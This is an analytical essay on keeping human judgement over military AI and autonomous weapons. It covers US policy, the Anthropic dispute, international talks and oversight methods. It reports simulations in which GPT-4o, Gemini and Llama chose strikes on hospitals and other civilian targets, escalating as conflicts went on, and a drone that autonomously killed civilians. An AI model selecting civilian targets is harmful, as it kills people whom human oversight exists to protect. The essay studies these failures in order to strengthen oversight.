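Exempting defensive weapons from review is sensible, because a person has the least time to help when they are used. The exemptions cover only weapons meant to hit equipment rather than people. But whether a weapon is reviewed then depends on its intended target, and it can hit something else. A Patriot system meant to shoot down missiles, for example, killed the crew of a Tornado jet.

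The boundary between the first and fifth rows is less clear than the table suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of a certain model. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometres away, which gives a search circle of about 314 square kilometres. The directive doesn't specify whether drones that search that circle and attack the tanks they find are finishing the operator's attack or choosing new targets.

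Decision-support software fits the directive even less well, because the directive covers only weapon systems. A program that only gives an officer a list of targets seems to fall outside it, unless the Pentagon treats the program as part of a weapon. Yet that list may affect a strike more than the missile's own computer does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring software like Maven under review. This could also overload the reviewers, because developers change such software every few weeks, and an update that substantially altered its algorithms or targets might need a new approval.

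Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent, and noted that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

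### Has the directive changed in 2026?

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have updated the directive without announcing it, as it did with another important targeting document in April. The latest public version is from January 2023.

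The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable for how AI is used. A new directive could meet these requirements with a human in the loop, on the loop, or in some cases neither. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

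The annual review is a real change, since the first and second versions came just over ten years apart. It could help the Pentagon close gaps like the one around decision-support software. It would also let officials loosen the rules a little each year, leaving the officers who design training around them less time to catch up.

In April, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to strike. The document is unclassified but not public, and Bloomberg has seen it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, a new chapter describes current systems as having a human in the loop and future ones in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The chapter states that fast wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It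 also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and notes the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But neither the directive nor the doctrine, as reported, would stop the Pentagon from changing that practice.

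### A strategy that ranks delay above misalignment

Defense Secretary Hegseth stated in his January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy later adopted the same trade-off in its *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The trade-off is part of what the Navy calls a "Wartime Approach", in which officials assess risks and clear obstacles as if the country were already at war.

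A reasonable argument for this is that no software is perfectly aligned with what its users want, so waiting for perfection would mean never using any. Delay can also kill people, for example if a drone arrives while a tool that would have detected it is still awaiting approval. A Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, which leaves officers plenty of time to check the result.

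Hegseth's comparison between the risk of delay and the risk of misalignment covers every use at once. A bad submarine plan can be corrected before the submarine sails, but a drone that misreads its orders may act before anyone can correct it. The risk of delay may be a hundred times greater than the risk of misalignment for one tool and a hundred times smaller for another. A single ranking gives officials no reason to distinguish between such tools, and some reason to avoid asking how their risks differ.

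The Navy plans to judge itself by "Mean Time to Effect", the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response or adaptation. This measure could encourage safety as well as speed. If sailors discover that a program mistakes fishing boats for attackers, repairing it in two days instead of two months would improve the score, but so would mistakenly striking a fishing boat sooner. According to The Decoder's list, none of the Navy's six stated goals is to measure or reduce errors, though one is to improve people's understanding of data and AI.

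The Pentagon also plans to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used. The mission statement doesn't mention human judgement. That matters less if the command has to follow Directive 3000.09 like everyone else, so much depends on what the directive's next version contains.

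Congress could set limits that the Pentagon can't rewrite alone. The research institute LawAI reports that drafts of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy. The Senate committee's draft would also authorise a command much like Hegseth's, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The bill had not passed by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

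### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon buys its most capable language models from private companies, which attach conditions to their use. In January 2026 it adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military reportedly used in planning strikes on Iran, refused to drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of people in the United States.

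The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm, Anthropic. The government shut the company out of its systems, and the dispute went to court. OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for classified networks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has similar red lines but relies on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them.

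The government argues that military decisions belong with commanders, who answer to elected leaders, rather than with companies, which don't. It also argues that a commander who depends on a model in battle can't risk losing it because the supplier dislikes the mission. Trump's June memorandum turns this concern into general policy. It tells agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on, and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see the contract rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

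Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can infer by combining scattered personal data. Tests could settle the question of reliability, at least for a particular weapon. A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails but less about the sensors, limits and safeguards that a weapons engineer would build around it, so its general refusal may rule out some uses that would be safe.

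The phrase "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law. The law of war does not specifically ban autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can revise or waive. A company that accepts the phrase is therefore largely trusting its customer to decide how much human judgement is appropriate. The government can fairly reply that otherwise each supplier would make its own rules of war, and an officer using software from five companies would have to follow five sets of rules.

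OpenAI's approach avoids some of this conflict, but it is unclear how it will work under the June memorandum. A technical safeguard that stops a model from choosing targets is also a way to prevent its use. The safeguard may be acceptable if the government approved it beforehand, but then the restriction would last only as long as the government wanted.

### Britain, NATO and China

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like its American counterpart, the phrase sets no limit on how many targets one person may approve and no minimum time for deciding. It could cover both an officer who studies one building for an hour and a sailor who watches a gun shoot down missiles.

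The practice may soon become looser. In June 2026 Semafor reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The remark reflects fear of a rival's automation, but an enemy's indifference to human control does not show that its faster weapons work better. ASGARD can reportedly already run without human approval, so a rule change might be enough to allow it to do so in practice.

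Semafor adds that other NATO members are debating similar changes. The alliance's principles would not clearly prevent those changes. In 2021 NATO committed its members to AI that is lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable, governable and as free of bias as they can make it. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. That supports having a human on the loop but doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, so allies can accept all six principles and still disagree about whether a drone may choose its own target.

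China's stated position appears stricter, but it may ban very few weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It described the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their functions beyond what people expect. Few militaries would want a weapon with all these features. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a working stop button would make it acceptable, even if the operator had no time to press it.

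China is also working on military AI. Georgetown University researchers cited by The Decoder analysed thousands of Chinese military purchasing requests and found tests of AI for uncrewed combat vehicles and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests don't show how much control Chinese officers would keep. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight but offers no evidence. British or American officials who want to relax a rule because of what China does should have more evidence than purchasing requests.

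### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva for their seventh review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

Before the conference, government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether they should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single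 state can block a proposal. A Ukrainian summary of reporting in The Guardian, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), describes Russia as drawing out the talks. It lists Ukraine, which has some of the strongest military reasons to want autonomous weapons, among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

The talks ran through the night and ended on the morning of 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an "instrument", a word that can mean anything from a declaration to a treaty, and will recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and saying a binding agreement remains possible. The ICRC regretted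 the missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee the month before in favour of negotiating an instrument.

Both views are fair. The experts previously discussed what rules might contain, and now have a mandate to write them. But the states that opposed a binding agreement in November can do so again in 2028, and the resulting text may not be binding.

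The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict or that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty could still allow a ship's automatic defence against missiles, perhaps with limits on where and how long it may run, but it would ban a drone that hunts soldiers by itself. This is roughly General Murray's distinction between shooting at machines and shooting at people. The treaty would do less about software that recommends targets to an officer, because the officer still formally makes the choice.

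Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, where no single state can block them. Governments did that for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put pressure on those three countries, whose competition worries supporters most, but it would begin without them.

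## How can human control be kept when time is short?

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement but doesn't define what that means for an officer with 90 seconds left. Armed forces can make some decisions before a fight and slow others down. They can also change what information officers see and how much each one receives. All of these methods have drawbacks, and none works in every situation.

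### Deciding before the fight

Before launching a weapon, a commander can specify the types of target it may attack, the area, the time and the number of shots, and have it shut off when it reaches any of these limits. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Advance limits take almost no time once the fight begins, because the commander has already made these decisions. But she will lose a target that leaves the area before the weapon reaches it.

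An attack in Ukraine shows how much depends on which limits people choose. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes the attack, a test of ten "Terminator" drones in a field near Bakhmut. Kokhanovskyy, their developer, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, civilians were safe only as long as they stayed out of the field.

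Russian operators programmed the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to fly to a particular gas station, and its own software most likely selected the final target, according to the L.A. Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026). Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says the software was probably aiming for propane tanks, but the drone missed and exploded nearby. Ukrainian officials said the drone's code revealed which types of objects its developers had trained it to attack, which makes it less likely that the drone simply flew to stored coordinates. Giving the drone a specific destination and a list of target types did not protect the people sheltering near the gas station.

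An automatic shut-off works only if the weapon's clock and position readings are accurate. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, a drone may leave its permitted area without detecting the error. Designers can make it abort when its position becomes too uncertain. That is safer for civilians, but it also lets the enemy defeat the drone with a jammer.

The main objection to advance permission is that nobody can foresee everything. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, says that a fighter may surrender or be wounded, civilians may enter the area, or the weapon may encounter a situation no one anticipated.

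Part of the reply is that a commander can keep the permission short. Suppose civilian vehicles cross the area at random, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one of them appears within t hours is

1 − e^(−t)

The figure is 39% for half an hour and 5% for three minutes. A smaller area would lower it further. Defenders can add that a gunner can't call back a shell either, though a shell is in the air for only about a minute, while a drone may search for an hour.

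This reply doesn't deal with surrender. A soldier may raise his hands while even the shortest permission to fire is in force, and the weapon would have to recognise the gesture and hold fire. The objection is much weaker against a ship's automatic defences when their targets are missiles, which can't surrender.

### Different rules for missiles, vehicles and people

A force can therefore set approval rules according to the target. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, accepts full autonomy for intercepting a missile that threatens a city, but says that weighing harm to civilians demands human consideration. He admits that the line is blurred, since a Ukrainian unit that attacks to push Russian troops back is arguably both attacking and defending. Rules based on the target and the people near it would avoid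 that problem. The table gives one possible set:

| Target | Rule | Time added | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | The machine fires within preset limits, and the crew can stop it | None | It mistakes a friendly jet for a missile |
| Military vehicle with no civilians nearby | A person approves each vehicle | Seconds to minutes | The vehicle is a bus, or its crew is surrendering |
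| A person, or any target near civilians | A person examines the evidence for each attack, and a second person does so if there is time | Minutes to hours | The target escapes, or troops die waiting for help |

American forces already refer some strikes to a higher authority for approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research on the thresholds for doing so, based on leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians required approval from the defense secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35.

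A threshold directs senior attention to the most serious cases, but it depends on the estimate of civilian deaths. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the software may predict no civilian deaths, and the strike will not reach the defense secretary. Ten strikes that each put 29 civilians at risk would also each fall below a threshold of 30.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes that pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would cover 2.5 kilometres during the shorter wait and 30 during the longer one. Crews could return fire in self-defence without the usual clearance, but Steckler points out that there are no rules on whether an autonomous system may act in self-defence.

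### Showing officers what might be wrong

A person who must approve a strike also needs to see reasons to refuse it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon of Army Rangers had been fighting in the mountains for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

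Such a display could also show whether several reports rest on the same evidence. Suppose the odds that an enemy is at some spot are 1 to 10, and each report is five times as likely if an enemy is there as if not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 125, which makes the probability about 93%. If all three observers are describing the same shadow, the odds rise only fivefold and the probability is about 33%. An officer who hears three confirmations over the radio can easily confuse the two situations.

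When the target is a building, the display could show the date of the latest image and list any conflicting sources and anything the software has not checked. An officer can read "last image: 2013" in a couple of seconds, though opening the files may take minutes. But if the software flags 300 of 1,000 targets and only five of the 1,000 are wrong, at most one warning in 60 concerns a real mistake, and officers may start to dismiss all the warnings.

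The experimental evidence for better displays is not encouraging so far. In the manoeuvring experiment, more transparent software did not help people reject bad advice. The Air Force's missile-recognition program was overconfident, so a confidence score would not have exposed its errors. Showing people specific evidence against the software's advice may work better than a general explanation or a single score, but developers would have to test that with serving officers.

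### Pauses and second reviewers

For a grave decision, software could keep the "approve" button locked for a minute or require a second officer to agree. Drinkall defines meaningful deliberation as the ability to assess and compare the machine's options critically, with enough time and an awareness of the machine's limits. A pause provides only the time, and an officer could let it pass without examining the options. It would be better to unlock the button once she has opened the latest image and recorded what she saw.

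A second reviewer, like a second sensor, helps most when it works independently of the first. If two independent reviewers each catch half of the errors, together they catch 75%. The second reviewer should therefore judge the evidence before learning what the first decided, and preferably look at another source.

Two reviewers also reject more good targets than one. If each independently rejects 10% of them by mistake and either can veto a strike, together they reject 19%. They can work at the same time, so the review need not take twice as long, but the force needs twice as many reviewers. The experiments at West Point and in Brussels tested individuals rather than pairs, so they don't show how much a second officer would help.

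### Limiting what reaches one person

A force can also cap the number of recommendations each officer receives. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, an officer can complete 24 in an eight-hour shift. The software would hold back the rest until an officer is free.

Figures from the Iran war suggest that a cap might be less of a burden than it seems. Steckler cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day for 20 minutes each would take about 208 officers working eight-hour shifts. But American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of 342 a day, which about 15 officers could have reviewed.

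The two numbers may measure different things, and staff have to consider more targets than forces strike. Forces also reportedly struck 1,000 targets on the first day, which is above the average. Even so, a force that can process 5,000 targets a day doesn't have to give its reviewers that many.

Commanders could get round a cap on decisions by treating a compound of six buildings as one target. The software also selects which cases to hold back, so a launcher that is about to move could be queued behind a bridge. Officers would need to set the priorities themselves and check some of the queued cases. A cap would be dangerous for a ship facing a swarm, where limits set in advance make more sense.

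### Records and audits

Keeping logs takes almost no time during a fight. Logs can help prevent later mistakes, though they come too late for the victims of the first one. Kreps points out that commercial apps soldiers adopt on their own won't produce the records she wants for each recommendation. She therefore advises forces to supply approved tools good enough for soldiers to use instead.

Someone also has to audit the logs. If 2% of approvals were faulty, auditors who checked 100 at random would still have a 13% chance of finding none, so one clean audit is weak evidence that officers are reviewing targets well. Auditors should also sample rejected targets and cases that the software filtered out. Steckler suggests anonymous channels through which service members can report failing systems, since a log may not record that a crew has stopped trusting its software.

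### One AI, two sets of rules

These methods would give very different results for a ship under missile attack and a planned strike on a building, even if the same AI classified objects from sensor data with 95% confidence in both cases.

| | Missile approaching a ship | Building identified as an ammunition depot |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 92 seconds | 24 hours |
| Decided beforehand | Height, speed, direction, distance and how long automatic fire is allowed | Which sources to check and who can approve |
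| What the software does | Identifies the missile and fires | Recommends a strike |
| What people do | Watch and stop it if they see a mistake | Examine the evidence and approve or refuse |
| If sources conflict | Fire, unless there are signs of a civilian aircraft | Hold the strike |
| Main person answerable | The captain who set the limits | The commander who approved the strike |

After a missile attack that morning, the fleet commander allows the ship's system to fire automatically. The captain restricts it to objects flying towards the ship at an altitude below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, and sets the permission to expire after four hours. When a missile appears 28 kilometres away, the system launches an interceptor within five seconds. The officer on watch can still break off the engagement if another sensor shows a mistake.

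Those limits would have excluded Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing through 13,500 feet at about 195 metres a second. The system could still fire automatically on a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship, and the crew would have to deal manually with a missile diving from high altitude. The captain has to decide which error is more dangerous that day. She is answerable for her settings, and the fleet commander is answerable for allowing automatic fire. The officer on watch is answerable only for what that officer could reasonably have seen and stopped in the time available.

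For the building, an analyst orders a new image and compares the address with public maps. She finds a playground. A second analyst, who hasn't seen her conclusion, also thinks the building is a school. The commander cancels the strike after about an hour, with 23 hours to spare. If there had been no playground, he would have asked for an estimate of civilian harm, approved the strike and had someone check live video just before launch.

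If he approved the strike without those checks, he would be answerable, and the software's 95% would not excuse him. An analyst who reported a check she hadn't made would also be answerable, as would managers who left a known error in the database. A developer who had hidden a fault would be answerable in either case. Directive 3000.09 supports this broad view. As quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, it requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

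People can be answerable for a decision, meaning they have to explain it, without being guilty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that new rules must reach beyond individual human intent, because existing law governs human decisions and many of these weapons are black boxes. He has a point when nobody intended the harm and everyone followed the procedure. Even then, a state can compensate the victims and change the procedure. Naming the responsible people before the weapon is used would also make it harder for them to blame someone else.

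### What three language models chose to strike

Officers can set better limits if they know how a system tends to fail. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested three general-purpose language models to see how often they would choose strikes on civilians.

Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He split each model's simulations equally between the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, a single model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to bombing. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as power plants, which serve both civilians and the military. Another model summarised the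 results of each turn before the next began.

All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations:

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes differed to a statistically significant degree only between Llama and Gemini. It did not differ significantly by region.

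Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected death toll based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll of the models' strikes on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each target's expected toll was fixed, so the average rose because the models chose more harmful targets as the conflict went on, a change that a single-question test would not have detected.

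The six countries could take up to 252 actions per simulation. If they had chosen at random, about 42 would have been civilian strikes, so even Llama mostly avoided civilian targets. But if a planning tool suggests bombing a hospital even once, a person has to notice and refuse. A threshold of 30 expected deaths would have sent every civilian strike in these simulations to a higher authority, since the lowest expected death toll among them was 64. That safeguard would fail if the software misidentified the hospital.

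The results don't show how often a fielded system would recommend an unlawful strike. The models played whole countries rather than advising a targeting officer, and no person reviewed their choices. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human comparison group, and armed forces may adapt models or use newer ones. But it does show that models can behave differently from one another in the same scenario. A military that replaces one model with another should therefore repeat its tests, even if the officer's screen looks the same.

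### Faster approval and the case for human judgement

Repeated tests take time, and Steckler argues that the American military adopts useful technology too slowly. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C drone helicopter in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That is sensible when a cheap drone crashes, but withdrawing a system after it has attacked the wrong people doesn't undo the attack.

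Steckler says testing and oversight should be "modernized, not eliminated", and criticises a 2025 order that cut nearly 74% of the staff and 80% of the budget of the Pentagon's testing office. He wants more test ranges and specialists who try to fool sensors and corrupt training data. Poor preparation can also slow adoption. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, a warship captain delayed an AI software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat.

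The Pentagon has tried to speed up approval of weapons that stop drones. Under a memorandum described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and generally finish legal reviews within ten days. They may reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions and need not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. That could save months without reducing scrutiny. But officials must give written reasons for refusing a request, and the announcement mentions no such duty for approving one. Requiring written reasons for both would remove an incentive to approve requests.

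Ramos focuses on the moment of firing rather than the months before it. He would accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. In close combat on the ground, he says, soldiers have to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He believes a machine only compares images with statistical patterns, and that more data and computing power won't give it judgement.

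Ramos's own story fits his argument poorly, because a trained person with good information made the wrong decision. Heller (2023) says that critics of autonomous weapons assume an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally, but Ramos does not assume he is one. He wants machines to inform the decision and a person to make it, and he told his commander at once that the mistake was his responsibility. His claim that AI can never replace human judgement in close combat is a prediction, and experimenters could test at least part of it by comparing how soldiers and software judge the same street scenes.

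In a reply to Heller, Marta Bo disputes that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. She also rejects the idea that accountability gaps are inevitable. Neither side can settle the question of accuracy in general, because software may be better than a tired gunner at recognising tanks but worse at recognising surrender.

Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* raises the possibility of certifying the weapon instead of having a person control each use. This suits a ship's gun with a narrow job better than a drone in a town, because a certificate is reliable only for the conditions covered by the tests. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of settings than older, more bounded systems were used in. A certificate could list the settings in which testers had tried the weapon and be valid only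 there.

Steckler's and Ramos's demands are largely compatible. The Pentagon could approve a reconnaissance drone in two weeks and still require a person to approve every attack on people. The demands would conflict if officials used faster approval to field weapons that fire by themselves in towns before anyone had tested them there.

### An exercise that tests oversight

A field exercise could measure how well officers supervise such systems. Organisers would give them 2,000 recommendations at each of three time limits, such as ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes, in varying order. In each set, 100 recommendations would be wrong because, for example, an ambulance was marked as a troop carrier or the record of a school was outdated. The officers would know that errors were possible but not how many there were.

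If the officers caught 50 of the 100 errors at one time limit, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 40% and 60%. The range would be somewhat wider if a few officers made most of the mistakes. Twenty officers sharing the work equally would each need almost 19 hours to complete all three sets, so an ordinary two-week exercise would be long enough.

They could then make the conditions harder one at a time. With cloud over the range, they would see whether officers reject a plan that relies on infrared sensors. They could cut the link to headquarters and count how many weapons stop, return or keep attacking. They could drive a mock ambulance into the target area after approval and count how many strikes the officers cancel in time. Kreps suggests giving identical inputs to several units to see whether one approves what another refuses.

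The report on the exercise should give the number of wrongful engagements as well as the speed. Suppose an officer reviews 60 recommendations an hour, 5% of them are wrong, and she misses half of the errors. She approves 1.5 wrongful strikes an hour. If she reviews six an hour and misses only a tenth of the errors, she approves 0.03 an hour. She works at a tenth of the speed and approves one-fiftieth as many wrongful strikes. The report should also give the number of valid targets she rejected or reached too late.
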